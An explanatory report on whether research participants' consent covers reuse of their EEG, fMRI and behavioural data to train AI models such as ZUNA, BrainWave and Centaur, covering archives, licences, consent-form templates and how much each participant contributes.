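# Consent and secondary use when brain and behaviour data from research participants train AI

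## What does it mean to reuse research data to train AI?

Researchers collect brain and behavioural data from participants who have usually agreed to take part in a scientific study. Brain data are measurements of the brain itself, such as MRI scans or electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Behavioural data are what participants chose, answered or did in an experiment, often trial by trial. AI developers now train models on both kinds of data to clean up or interpret brain signals, to predict what people will choose, or to make a model process information more as people do. This is a secondary use, meaning a use for a purpose other than the one for which the data were collected. People disagree about whether the participants' original agreement covers this use and, if it does not, who may decide whether to allow it.

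One set of recordings shows how this reuse happens. Researchers at the University of California San Diego recorded the resting EEG of 15 people with Parkinson's disease and 16 healthy volunteers, a few minutes at a time. The patients came twice, once on their medication and once off it. The recordings went into OpenNeuro, a public archive of brain data, and a second archive, NEMAR, holds a copy titled *UC San Diego Resting State EEG Data from Patients with Parkinson's Disease*. From there they went into AI training when Shahi, Aristimunha and Delorme (2026), in *EEGDash Corpus*, retrained REVE, a general-purpose EEG model from 2025, on EEG from 7,272 people, including these 31.

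Companies also download data from the same archive. Zyphra, an AI company in San Francisco, trained a model named ZUNA on 208 public datasets from OpenNeuro and a large collection of hospital EEG at Temple University. In *ZUNA*, Warner, Mago and colleagues (2026) put the total at about 2 million channel-hours (a channel-hour is one electrode recording for one hour). Their paper names the two sources but not each OpenNeuro dataset, so a San Diego participant cannot tell from it whether Zyphra used their recording. On the company's website, Warner, Mago and colleagues present the model as an early step towards turning thought into text, and as part of a mission to build "human-aligned superintelligence". People who gave a few minutes of recordings to help Parkinson's research may have contributed to that mission in a very small way.

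### What consent to research is for

In the United States, the usual starting point is the Belmont Report of April 1979. Congress had created a national commission in 1974 to identify the ethical principles behind research on people. The commission's report, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps online as *Read the Belmont Report*, cites the experiments on concentration camp prisoners and the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from Black men with syphilis to avoid interrupting the research.

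The commission settled on three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own decisions, and protecting those who are not. Beneficence means avoiding harm and maximizing likely benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives its benefits. Consent derives mainly from respect for persons, under which people should have "the opportunity to choose what shall or shall not happen to them".

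The Belmont Report requires information, comprehension and voluntariness for consent. Researchers must tell participants about the procedure, its purpose, and its expected risks and benefits, and offer them the chance to ask questions and to withdraw at any time. They must also check that participants have understood. Nobody may threaten participants or tempt them with an improper reward. Because researchers must disclose a study's purpose as well as its risks, concealing the purpose of a harmless study would still violate these requirements, except under the narrow conditions the report sets for incomplete disclosure.

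How much to tell people is harder to settle. The commission suggested the standard of a "reasonable volunteer", who gets no treatment from the study and so may want to know more than a patient would. Some reasonable volunteers would probably want to know that a company might train a general-purpose model on their brain activity. But the commission was writing about studies in which a researcher meets participants and can describe what is about to happen. A developer who downloads the data ten years later never meets the participants, and the researcher may not have been able to foresee this use when they signed the consent form.

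### How a model learns from recordings

A model of this kind consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. ZUNA has 380 million weights. Before training, the weights are close to random and the output is useless. During training, a program feeds the model one example after another. For each example, it measures how far the output is from the right answer and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller.

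Experts can supply the right answers that a model learns from. For a traditional seizure detector, neurologists mark each stretch of EEG as "seizure" or "non-seizure", and the model learns to reproduce their marks. This is slow and expensive. Zyphra instead blanked out some of the channels in five-second stretches of EEG and had its model reconstruct them from the others. The hidden channels served as the right answers, so no one had to label anything, and recordings from any study could be used. The model trained on nearly 25 million such stretches.

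Developers call this broad first stage pretraining. The model learns general patterns in brain signals, much as a language model learns grammar. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of examples, usually labelled, for one particular task. This can take very few examples. In *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026) cite a model that needed only five to learn to detect early-stage Alzheimer's disease. The "brain foundation models" in their title are general-purpose models pretrained on large collections of brain data and later adapted to many tasks.

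### Four kinds of secondary use

Reuse can be close to what a participant agreed to or far from it, and treating all reuse alike hides the difference.

Reuse is closest to the original research when a new team uses the data for the same purpose. The curators of the San Diego recordings ask users to cite papers from 2013, 2015 and 2019, all on EEG in Parkinson's disease. If another laboratory checked those findings against the same files, it would be doing what the patients had come to help with. This barely counts as secondary use because only the researchers have changed, although the patients never met the new team.

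Reuse for a new scientific purpose moves further from the original study. A psychologist might use the healthy volunteers' recordings to study ageing. The volunteers signed up for scientific research, though not on that question, and the results would still go to other scientists.

Hanley and colleagues give an example of commercial reuse, in which a company trains a seizure detector on hospital EEG and sells it to hospitals. Patients may reasonably ask who profits, though they could at least have guessed that seizure recordings would be useful for this purpose.

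When developers train a general-purpose AI model, they have not yet decided what it will be used for. Hanley and colleagues argue that the need for labels used to work as a "structural protection". Data with seizure labels ended up in seizure models because they were of little use for anything else. Pretraining needs no labels, so that limit is gone. They imagine an academic group that releases a model for clinical research, and a surveillance firm that downloads it and builds a product to track employees' stress and attention. Neither the participants nor the academics could reasonably have foreseen this. The example is hypothetical, and the old limit was a side effect of the cost of labelling, which nobody had promised to participants. Still, the argument about labels holds, because it follows from how training with and without labels works.

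Real projects do not always fit one of these descriptions. ZUNA comes from a company that releases it for free. Warner and colleagues say that models like it could show how much information about the brain reaches the scalp at all, which is clearly a scientific question. The Belmont Report defines research as activity designed to test a hypothesis or otherwise contribute to generalizable knowledge, and a training run with a published paper plausibly fits that definition. The same run also brings the company closer to its thought-to-text product. If a consent form uses the word "research", whether it covers such a run depends largely on which of these descriptions counts.

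### Names removed, access granted

Before researchers share recordings, they normally de-identify them by removing names and other listed identifiers. The remaining data can still be intimate. In *EEG Mortality Dataset in Parkinson's Disease*, Jamshidi, Espinoza and colleagues (2025) shared clinic recordings on OpenNeuro without names but with a label showing whether each person had since died. De-identification also does not guarantee anonymity, because brain activity differs enough between people to work somewhat like a fingerprint when somebody has a second recording to compare.

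Archives then release the data in one of two main ways. Under open access, anyone may download them, subject at most to a public licence. The San Diego recordings carry a CC0 licence, under which depositors waive their copyright and attach no conditions. The curators ask users to write to them before submitting a paper, and strongly advise against training a classifier on so small a sample to tell patients from healthy people. But they concede on NEMAR's page that, because the data are free to download, "we cannot stop your publication". Their warning was about misleading patients with bad statistics, not about pooling the recordings with thousands of others to pretrain a model.

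This sort of openness is normal for EEG data. Of the 77 redistributable datasets that Shahi and colleagues assembled, 52 are CC0 and only one forbids commercial use. These licences record what the depositors permit, so a developer who checks only the licence does not learn what the participants permitted in the consent form.

Under controlled access, an archive releases data only to applicants whom it has checked and who accept binding terms, typically in a contract called a data use agreement. The agreement might forbid recipients to try to identify anyone or to pass the files on. The checks range from serious review to little more than registration, and Hanley and colleagues find that the terms also vary greatly. Four clinical archives that require registration or an agreement supplied about 50,000 of the 61,415 hours of data used to train the original REVE.

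A "controlled" archive can still be used commercially. Zyphra trained on Temple's collection, which is one of those four archives. So did Emotiv, which sells EEG headsets and, according to Hanley and colleagues, combined the Temple recordings with its own data.

Closing the clinical archives to developers might not change much either. Shahi and colleagues retrained REVE without any of the four, on 14,075 hours of openly licensed EEG. With its weights fixed and a simple classifier added on top, the retrained model scored 0.331 on seven tasks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original scored 0.333. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the retrained model scored 0.273 against a published 0.325, and they attribute part of that gap to differences in scoring. One model retrained twice is limited evidence, but it suggests that the open archives alone are enough to pretrain a useful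 model.

### Why a model can outlast its data

Suppose a San Diego participant changes their mind and OpenNeuro deletes the recording. NEMAR still has its own copy. Shahi and colleagues have put a converted copy on Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets and models. Anyone else who downloaded the files still has them. Tracking down every copy would be tedious, but complete deletion can at least be defined.

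Deleting a recording does not change a model already trained on it, because the model's weights are stored in a separate file that contains no recordings. That file is also easy to copy, since ZUNA's 380 million weights take up only about 1.5 gigabytes. Zyphra released ZUNA under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell it. Braindecode, an open-source software project for EEG analysis, has already posted an identical copy of the model's encoder, the half that turns EEG into an internal summary, so that its users do not depend on Zyphra's repository staying unchanged. Users who fine-tune that copy make further models, and they have no reason to know who was in the original data. *ZUNA1.1* (Warner, Mago and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor trained on about 3.5 million channel-hours, but the first ZUNA is still available to download.

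A data use agreement binds the party that signed it, but a stranger who downloads the weights of a model trained on the data has signed nothing with the archive. Whether the model itself counts as "data" under the agreement depends on the wording. The Belmont commission could take the right to withdraw for granted in a study with a beginning and an end, but it is not obvious what a participant could withdraw from a trained model.

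### Where could permission come from?

The San Diego patients gave their recordings in or before 2013, when no consent form could have described a general-purpose EEG model. If nobody foresaw such a use, there are four places to look for permission.

Permission to reuse the data might come from the original consent, if agreeing to "research" or to "future studies" is broad enough to include AI training. It might come from an ethics committee, the body that reviews research on people (in the United States, an institutional review board), which could judge the new use on the participants' behalf. A company that downloads open files may have no such committee to ask. Permission might also come from the law, which can allow a use without anyone asking the participants, for instance because their names have been removed. Or a developer might have taken the files without anyone's permission because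 they were available. Hanley and colleagues ask what basis, if any, could authorise reuse beyond what participants expressly agreed to, and they leave the question open.

Medicine has faced versions of this problem in three areas, and their lessons are worth testing against brain and behavioural data. Biobanks, which store samples and linked data for many future studies, have spent decades asking people to agree to research that nobody has designed yet. Courts have heard from patients and families who learned that others were profiting from their tissue. Research regulators have had to decide when a study on stored material still counts as a study on a person. All three areas developed largely around blood, cells and medical records. Unlike a blood sample, which is kept in one place and eventually runs out, a recording can be copied and held in many places at once. Some behavioural data,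 such as a list of someone's choices in an experiment, was also never part of their body.

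## How do brain recordings and behavioural records train AI systems?

Some developers pretrain brain foundation models on large pools of recordings. Others adjust a speech or language model until its internal activity predicts brain scans, or fine-tune a language model on the choices people made in experiments. How much the data improve the resulting systems differs a lot between methods, which matters to anyone defending this reuse as a public benefit. There is good evidence that brain recordings improve models that interpret brain signals. Small experiments have found that brain data also improve speech and language models, but developers can sometimes get the same gains without scanning anyone. Behavioural data make a language model much better at predicting what people do in familiar experiments, but this doesn't necessarily make the model more capable.

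### Filling in hidden parts of a recording

Like ZUNA, many brain foundation models learn by filling in hidden parts of a recording. In *BrainWave*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2024) cut each recording into short patches and converted each patch into a chart of how strong each frequency was from moment to moment. They then hid some of the patches and trained a model to fill them in from the rest. The training data contained more than 3 billion patches.

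Developers can then fine-tune the model or use it without further training. In one test, Yuan and colleagues gave BrainWave eight labelled examples from each group, averaged the model's internal summaries for each group, and assigned each new example to the group with the nearest average. On a dataset for diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in adults, this method ranked a random patient as more likely to have ADHD than a random healthy person 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

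BrainWave's patches came from 40,907 hours of recordings of 15,997 people, aged from infancy to over 90, some healthy and some with brain disorders. Part of the data came from electrodes inside the skull, which doctors use only in the most severe cases. By comparison, Hanley and colleagues put the training data for a traditional seizure detector at roughly 80 hours. They also cite BrainLM, which trained on 6,700 hours of functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Training datasets have grown quickly. *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning* (2025), a survey, lists 1 terabyte of data for an early model called Brant, 4 for its successor and 13.8 for BrainWave.

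Much of the data comes from archives that hospitals and universities built for other purposes. The Temple University Hospital corpus, which Zyphra and others trained on, holds EEG recordings from over 14,000 patients. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative followed more than 1,700 people with varying degrees of cognitive impairment, and their MRI scans were used to develop a model called BrainIAC.

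Yuan and colleagues found that BrainWave outperformed three other pretrained models in all 28 of their experiments. But developers choose their own tests and comparison models, so broader comparisons are stronger evidence. In *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 30 EEG foundation models and 25 conventional ones on 57 tasks, including sleep, emotion and imagined movement. The foundation models did better than the conventional ones on most tasks. To isolate the effect of pretraining, the researchers also trained ten of the models twice on each task, once from the pretrained weights and once from random ones. By the end of training, all ten did better on average with pretraining.

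That advantage grew with the number of labelled examples the models had for the task. Pretraining improved scores by an average of 0.4% with 2% of the labelled data and 8.2% with all of it. This counts against developers' frequent promotion of these models as a way around scarce labels, at least for models that they fine-tune in full.

*EEG-FM-Audit* (2026) found that leading foundation models clearly performed best on two large clinical datasets, but after careful tuning, a simple conventional network called EEGNet outperformed them on a small dataset of imagined movements. Both large datasets come from Temple, so any model pretrained on Temple's recordings may have had an advantage.

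Training on more recordings does improve EEG models. Chen and colleagues tested this with REVE, the EEG model that Shahi and colleagues retrained on open data. They pretrained the same version on amounts of data ranging from 600 to 30,000 hours. Average scores rose by 6.7 percentage points on test data from people whose recordings were also used in fine-tuning, and by 4.2 points on data from new people, or about one point for each doubling of the pretraining data. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones, so a developer who wants a better EEG model has more reason to look for recordings than to make the model larger.

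### Tuning a speech model to match brain scans

A brain foundation model takes brain data as its input. *fMRI-LM* (2025) extends this approach by converting fMRI data into units that a language model can process alongside words. Brain-tuning instead gives a model speech, text or video as input and trains it to predict the brain data.

Suppose a volunteer lies in a scanner and listens to a story. Every two seconds or so, the scanner produces an image made of tiny cubes called voxels, each with a value for the activity there. Researchers feed the same audio to a speech model and add a small layer that turns the model's internal activity into a prediction for each voxel. Call the measured values $y$ and the predicted ones $\hat{y}$. In its simplest form, the loss, which is the number that training reduces, is the squared gap between them:

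$$L_{\text{brain}} = \lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert^2$$

Training changes the speech model's own weights as well as the added layer, so its internal activity comes to carry more of the information that predicts the scans. A model that trained only on this could forget what it was originally for. Some researchers therefore keep the original objective and add the brain term to it:

$$L = w_{\text{task}}\,L_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{brain}}\,L_{\text{brain}}$$

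For a language model, $L_{\text{task}}$ measures how badly the model predicts missing or upcoming words. The two values of $w$ set how much each goal counts.

In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) tuned speech models only to predict brain scans. The scans came from eight people who had each listened to 27 stories from the *Moth Radio Hour* podcast, 6.4 hours in all. For each listener, they tuned a separate copy of three models, each with about 90 million weights. The tuned models did better than the originals on five of six tasks, including speech recognition and identifying speech sounds. On the sixth, recognizing emotion, one model improved slightly and the other two got slightly worse. Two of the models also matched new scans from the brain's language regions about 30% better. The third, OpenAI's Whisper, showed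 no significant gain there, even though its task scores went up.

To check that the content of the scans mattered, Moussa and colleagues scrambled them so that they no longer lined up with the audio. Models tuned on the scrambled scans generally did worse than the originals. The models had evidently learned something from the real scans, but they may be able to learn the same thing from other sources. In a follow-up, *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) tuned one model on three people's scans together. This raised its match with brain activity by up to 50%, and the model needed only about a fifth as much data to fit a new person. On the two language tasks they tested, however, it only matched a model that they had tuned to the internal activity of Llama 2, an ordinary language model from Meta, which can be collected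 without scanning anyone.

Brain-tuning has also failed to carry over to new settings. In *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition*, Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva (2025) used scans of six people watching the sitcom *Friends* to tune an audio-video model to a brain region involved in understanding other people, with one copy per viewer. The tuned models improved at detecting sarcasm in sitcoms, even after the researchers removed every *Friends* clip from the test. They did not improve at judging emotion or sentiment in YouTube videos of people talking to the camera.

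In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) instead trained text models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting words well. They compared these with models trained the same way on shuffled scans. The models trained to predict brain activity badly did worse overall on more than 200 tests of linguistic skill. The difference was clear for two of the three kinds of model, but for GPT-2 it narrowly missed statistical significance on one set of scans and was inconsistent on the other. They also used the two-part loss to tune models towards the scans, and these models improved on the originals mainly in grammar and meaning.

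All four of these papers share an author, Mariya Toneva of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) cites preliminary gains that a different group obtained by tuning audio models on the *Friends* scans, so the effect probably does not depend on one laboratory. The largest model in the four papers has about a billion weights, and none of these results show that brain data would improve a commercial model hundreds of times larger.

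### Why some AI safety researchers want brain data

Mineault and colleagues also see uses for brain data beyond speech recognition. Developers currently teach AI systems what people want mostly through behaviour, such as the text people write and the answers they prefer. A model can learn a shortcut that copies this behaviour but fails badly in situations its training did not cover. Mineault and colleagues argue that brain activity reflects how a person reached a decision as well as what they decided, so a model that also trained on brain data might handle new situations more as a person would. They expect the most benefit where people struggle to label or explain what they are doing, as in moral judgement and social intuition, or where behaviour may hide what matters, such as an intent to deceive.

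The idea that training on brain data could make AI models safer is still a hypothesis. In late 2024, Mineault and colleagues wrote that they had not yet seen a clear demonstration of brain data improving a model in a way directly relevant to safety. They cite one attempt to tune language models on fMRI data from people making moral decisions, which showed no effect, possibly because there was too little data.

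Researchers can also train AI on data that are cheaper to collect than brain recordings. Mineault and colleagues cite figures of about 39 bits of information per second for speech and at most about 10 for a wide range of other behaviour. The best fMRI result they list recovers about 7, from a machine that needs its own room and technicians. They accept that researchers should first find a use for which brain data offer something that behaviour does not. For such uses, they recommend recording a small number of people for at least tens of hours each, and ideally hundreds. If researchers follow that advice, a few people will contribute a very large share of the data.

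### Centaur and ten million choices

Behavioural data are easier to collect in bulk. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) assembled a dataset called Psych-101 from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. The researchers wrote out each participant's session as plain text, giving the instructions and then, for each trial, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. The dataset contains 253,597,411 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

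They used it to fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Changing all of those weights would have been expensive, so they froze them and added small trainable parts called low-rank adapters. A language model repeatedly multiplies its input by large grids of weights. If $W$ is one such grid, the adapter adds a correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ has only eight columns and $A$ only eight rows, so together they contain far fewer numbers than $W$. The adapters together were 0.15% of the size of the original model. During training, the program scored the model only on the participants' responses, by how much probability it had given each one. Training took about five days on a single processor.

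Binz and colleagues held out data from 10% of the participants to test the resulting model, Centaur. Their measure of error, negative log-likelihood, is lower when a model gives more probability to the choices people made. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for the specialized models that psychologists had built for particular experiments. This means Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialized models. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment.

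The researchers then changed the experiments. Psych-101 includes a task in which people travel by spaceship to look for treasure, and Centaur also predicted people well in a version with magic carpets (an error of 0.51, against 0.63 for Llama). It did well on a game with three options, although Psych-101 included similar games only with two options or more than three. It also predicted answers to logic questions from a law school admission test better than Llama did, though the researchers had deliberately left such problems out of the training data. Its error on these questions was much higher than on the magic carpet task, at 1.65 against Llama's 1.92.

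### Prediction or explanation?

Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, but Orr, Pirolli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that it leads away from one, towards a model of behaviour with no cognition in it. They also point out that the first version of the Centaur paper called it the first true unified model of human cognition, a claim the published version tempered. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes separating two issues and comparing them: how closely a model's output resembles human behaviour, and how well its workings fit established theories of human learning.

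One criticism of Centaur is that it may simply continue the pattern of a person's earlier choices, without using information about the experiment. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that two teams, each testing Centaur on four experiments, found that it kept most of its accuracy when they removed the task instructions or left only the past choices.

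Oh and Gobet tested 27 experiments with smaller models, which they had trained on Psych-101 in much the same way. They kept the layout of each session but replaced what the person saw, and the feedback they received, with generic placeholders. This removed about 76% of what the models had gained from training and pushed them below chance. The result answers part of the criticism, since the change would hardly have affected a model that relied only on past choices. It does not answer Orr and colleagues, and Oh and Gobet do not try to. They say that such models explain nothing about how a person arrives at a choice. They consider the models useful for estimating how predictable people are in a given experiment, which shows psychologists how much their own theories could improve.

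Oh and Gobet also found that a model with 0.6 billion weights matched their reproduction of Centaur on new participants, so predicting people in these experiments does not take a very large model. All fourteen of their fine-tuned models beat the best model without behavioural training on experiments within Psych-101, but only three did so on 18 experiments from outside it. The models had learned a great deal from the participants' choices about these 160 experiments, but much less about people in general.

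### Imitating one person

Centaur predicts what someone will do from that person's earlier choices in the same session. It contains no separate model of any participant. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to imitate particular individuals. They interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered questions as that person would. On a standard social survey, the model's answers matched the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. The model was not trained on the interviews but read the transcript each time. A researcher can therefore end the imitation by deleting the transcript, which would not work if the model had been trained on it.

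Later projects train on wider sources. Oh and Gobet describe Be.FM (2025), which uses behavioural science research; Socrates (2025), which uses large social surveys and participants' demographic details; and HumanLLM (2026), which uses social media. The projects' aims range from reproducing the spread of opinion in a population to predicting what an individual will do. Social media users have not joined a study, so the more developers train on social media, the less of the training data the rules for research participants will cover.

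### How much does one participant contribute?

An average participant in Psych-101 supplied about 178 choices and made up 0.0017% of the people in the dataset. Oh and Gobet's results allow a rough estimate of how much those choices improved a model. When they trained their largest model on all of the data instead of half, its error fell by 0.008, from about 0.5. The second half represents some 27,000 people, so each of them reduced the error by about 0.0000003 on average, and removing one person's data would make no detectable difference.

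The same calculation gives very different answers elsewhere:

| System | People | One person's average contribution | Share of the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 60,092 | 178 choices | 0.0017% |
| BrainWave | 15,997 | 2.6 hours of recordings | 0.006% |
| Moussa and Toneva's jointly tuned speech model | 3 | about 16 hours of scans | 33% |
| One interview agent | 1 | a two-hour interview | 100% |

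These shares are averages, and a person with a rare condition may affect a brain foundation model more than their share suggests. Still, a participant whose data trained Centaur could fairly say it made no difference, while someone whose scans made up a third of a model's training set could not.

### Which companies train on this data?

Zyphra has named its sources of EEG, but for most of the companies that Hanley and colleagues discuss, the public evidence consists of announcements and press coverage. Piramidal, a start-up, is testing a brain foundation model with the Cleveland Clinic to help neurologists monitor patients in intensive care. Muse sells EEG headbands and has begun building such models into them for sleep tracking and other uses. Synchron, which makes a brain implant, has announced its own foundation model to run alongside the implant. The trade press reported in March 2025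 that Synchron was working with the chip maker Nvidia and that the model would train directly on brain activity. These announcements describe what the companies want to build, but not whose recordings they use or on what terms.

Centaur came mostly from universities and public research institutes, although one author worked at Google DeepMind and the underlying model was Meta's. Despite this company involvement, the participants' choices did not go directly into a product.

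Implant makers have a much closer relationship with the people whose data they hold, because they know who their participants are and can ask them about AI training before recording anything. Mineault and colleagues noted in 2024 that several companies were testing implants in clinical trials, which makes the recipients research participants as well as patients. According to Hanley and colleagues, Synchron, Neuralink and Paradromics stream data continuously from people with their devices.

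## What were participants in brain and behaviour studies told?

The best-informed participants agreed that researchers could post their brain scans online for anyone to use and read that a company might profit from the results, but the standard form they signed did not mention AI. Patients whose hospital EEGs trained many of the same models may have heard nothing about research. In psychology, researchers compiling the largest datasets for AI training did not use participants' consent as a criterion for selecting experiments.

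### What the standard form for sharing brain scans covers

OpenNeuro recommends that researchers use a template from Open Brain Consent, a working group that merged what it considered the best parts of existing consent forms and consulted experts in research ethics. The group's home page, *Make open data sharing a no-brainer for ethics committees*, also offers sample forms that ethics committees have approved.

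Open Brain Consent's *Ultimate consent form* comes in two main versions, one for studies that share all their data publicly and one for studies that keep some behind controlled access. There is also a GDPR edition of Open Brain Consent's *Ultimate consent form* for studies under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data-protection law. The three differ most on purpose:

| | All data public | Part public, part controlled | GDPR edition |
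|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of reuse | Research on any topic | Research on any topic | Medical and cognitive neuroscience |
| Who gets the data | Anyone | Anyone for some data; approved academic or commercial investigators for the rest | Other institutions, with a data user agreement outside the EU |
| Commercial products | Possible, with no share of profits | Possible, with no share of profits | The same, but researchers may delete this part |
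| Withdrawal | Deletion only before the data enter the database | Deletion only before the data enter the database | At any time, but not from copies already shared |
| AI training | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Taken literally, the public version covers much AI training. It lists "new diagnostic tests, new drugs or other commercial products" among the possible results, and an AI model could be one of the other products, but the named examples would make most people think of medicine. The form also describes every future use as research, and a company that trains a model on public scans, publishes nothing and sells the result is not obviously doing research. The GDPR edition is narrower. A model that detects epilepsy fits within medical neuroscience, but tuning a speech model on someone's scans to improve its word recognition probably doesn't.

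Participants who sign the public version must accept sharing to join the study, so their signatures don't show whether they are happy for companies to use their scans or put up with it because they wanted to take part. Survey answers about only "future research" wouldn't show this either. To learn whether participants accept AI training, a researcher would have to ask about it directly, and ask separately about universities and companies.

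Under the template, researchers keep participants' names and contact details for a set number of years, in case someone finds a medical problem in a scan, and then destroy them. After that, nobody can ask these participants about a new use of their data.

Many older recordings come from people who cannot have signed a form based on this template. The project's copyright notice starts in 2015, and the San Diego Parkinson's patients were recorded in or before 2013. Participants in open brain studies are likely to have read no more than the template contains.

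### From consent form to licence

Researchers who upload a dataset to OpenNeuro must accept the conditions listed in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. These include having any ethics permissions needed to share the data publicly, and removing names, dates and facial features. The dataset becomes public under a CC0 licence within 36 months, or up to 48 with extensions. The listed conditions don't require uploaders to supply the consent form, so anyone who downloads the data has to trust that the uploader read it correctly.

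A participant who signed the template agreed to "future research", but CC0 also allows uses other than research. In *The OpenNeuro resource for sharing of neuroscience data*, Markiewicz, Gorgolewski and colleagues (2021) say they chose CC0 to make data available to as many researchers and citizen-scientists as possible. OpenNeuro used to accept a licence that required users to credit the source. It stopped because such a requirement often has no legal force for facts and because researchers were left unsure of what they could do. These reasons are sensible, but they concern how scientists treat each other's work and have little to do with what participants expected.

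Markiewicz and colleagues argue that truly informed consent means telling participants that their data may become public and that nobody can guarantee confidentiality forever. Both warnings are about who might see the data or recognize the person, so neither would help someone whose only objection is to what a company might build with the data.

Participants could not easily find out later how their data had been used, either. According to OpenNeuro's *User Guide*, people can download public datasets without an account. The archive distributed 406 terabytes in the year to April 2021. Markiewicz and colleagues had to estimate reuse by searching for publications, and found more than 150. This method misses companies that train models on the data without publishing anything.

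Other archives set different conditions. DANDI, an archive for neurophysiology data, requires uploaders to make sure that sensitive personal data are either suitably anonymized or "fully consent cleared". An uploader who has anonymized the data can therefore meet this condition without checking that the consent form allowed open sharing. EEGNet, a platform for sharing EEG data, forbids users from re-identifying participants or contacting them again. This protects privacy but prevents developers from asking participants directly for permission.

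### Hospital patients whose recordings became an archive

The patients in Temple's EEG collection came to the hospital for medical care. Obeid and Picone (2016), in *The Temple University Hospital EEG Data Corpus*, report that their team later recovered 14 years of recordings from more than 1,500 CD-ROMs. The first release covered 10,874 people aged from under one to over 90. The team removed 18 types of identifier and matched each recording with the neurologist's report, which described the patient's history and medication.

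Temple's ethics committee approved the project. The paper does not mention anyone asking the patients for permission or telling them about it. US research rules can allow this. The collection is central to brain foundation models, yet the patients in it may never have consented to research.

Obeid and Picone built the collection for machine learning, but the patients had no reason to expect that their data would be used to train AI. Obeid and Picone argued that hospitals held huge amounts of valuable data while researchers had too little to train on. They hoped for better diagnostic tools, which could help patients like those in the collection. They did not discuss general-purpose models.

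The collection's managers have since tightened access, though without giving patients more control over the data. In 2016, users needed only to register with a valid email address. The Neural Engineering Data Consortium (NEDC) now asks for a signed form so that it can track who downloads the data, according to its current access page, *Electroencephalography (EEG) Resources*. The consortium has also stopped distributing the neurologists' reports, but it will search them on behalf of users who send in a suitable program. Researchers who downloaded the reports earlier may still have them.

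### Implant trials and paid online studies

People in an implant trial at least know which company is recording them. But an implant needs its user's data to work, so a consent form that mentioned only "improving the device" could mean adjusting the software for one person or pretraining a model for every future customer. A participant would reasonably want to know which. Hanley and colleagues note that some implant companies openly hope to sell to ordinary consumers one day, so someone who joins a trial to help other people with paralysis may also be helping to develop a consumer product.

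People on a paid panel such as Prolific, which recruits participants for online studies, accept the platform's terms when they join and then usually agree to a separate consent page for each study. Someone who completes hundreds of short studies may have agreed to hundreds of different statements about data sharing. Payment for their time does not by itself give a researcher permission to publish their answers or a developer permission to train AI on them.

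### How 160 experiments became one dataset

Psych-101, the dataset used to train Centaur, shows how easily researchers can overlook consent when they combine studies. Binz and colleagues chose experiments that had public trial-level data, could be converted to text without losing much information, and together covered a broad range of topics. These criteria did not address what participants had agreed to or the licence on the original data.

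The compilers then released the combined training data under a single licence. Marcel Binz, who led the project, lists the data on Hugging Face as *Psych-101* under Apache 2.0, the same permissive licence that Zyphra chose for ZUNA. A developer could not tell from this licence whether the form for one of the 160 experiments had promised participants that only academics would use their answers. Binz and colleagues put tighter terms on the test data, which users can download only after accepting conditions and may not share in altered form. They probably did this to keep test answers out of AI training, so that the test stays fair.

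Later researchers can rely on Psych-101 without going back to the original studies. In their ethics statement, Oh and Gobet say that the dataset is public and anonymized, that they collected no new data from people, and that they did not try to re-identify anyone. These points are relevant to privacy, but they don't show that participants agreed to AI training. Oh and Gobet also encourage people to use their models for science, but others can ignore this request because the weights are openly available.

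In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) introduce Psych-201, a much larger successor dataset with 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people. They put out a call on social media, and researchers submitted experiments through GitHub, a code-sharing site. Reviewers then checked each submission for obvious formatting or programming errors.

According to the instructions in a contributor's copy of the *Psych-201* repository, contributors had to supply a reference to the paper and a link to the original data. They had to provide a statement about ethics approval only if no paper or preprint existed. This is a reasonable shortcut for establishing that someone reviewed the original experiment, since journals usually ask about ethics approval. But the ethics committee approved an experiment on, say, memory or gambling, and may never have considered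 whether participants' answers could train AI. Contributors were not asked for the consent form or the licence on the original data.

Psych-201 also has more personal information than Psych-101. Contributors could add each participant's age, nationality, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire scores, including scores for anxiety. Some experiments studied children, whose parents would normally have given permission. Binz and colleagues tested whether language models predicted each person's behaviour better when given this information, and found almost no benefit. They still see it as useful for building models of individuals in future.

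Researchers hope that models of human behaviour will one day simulate patients for trainee psychiatrists and predict how the public will respond to a new policy. In one of the experiments whose data trained such a model, participants pressed a key to show whether "bunkpunk" was an English word. It's hard to see how they could have expected to contribute to either use. The risk to each participant is probably very small, but they could not decide whether they approved of the purpose.

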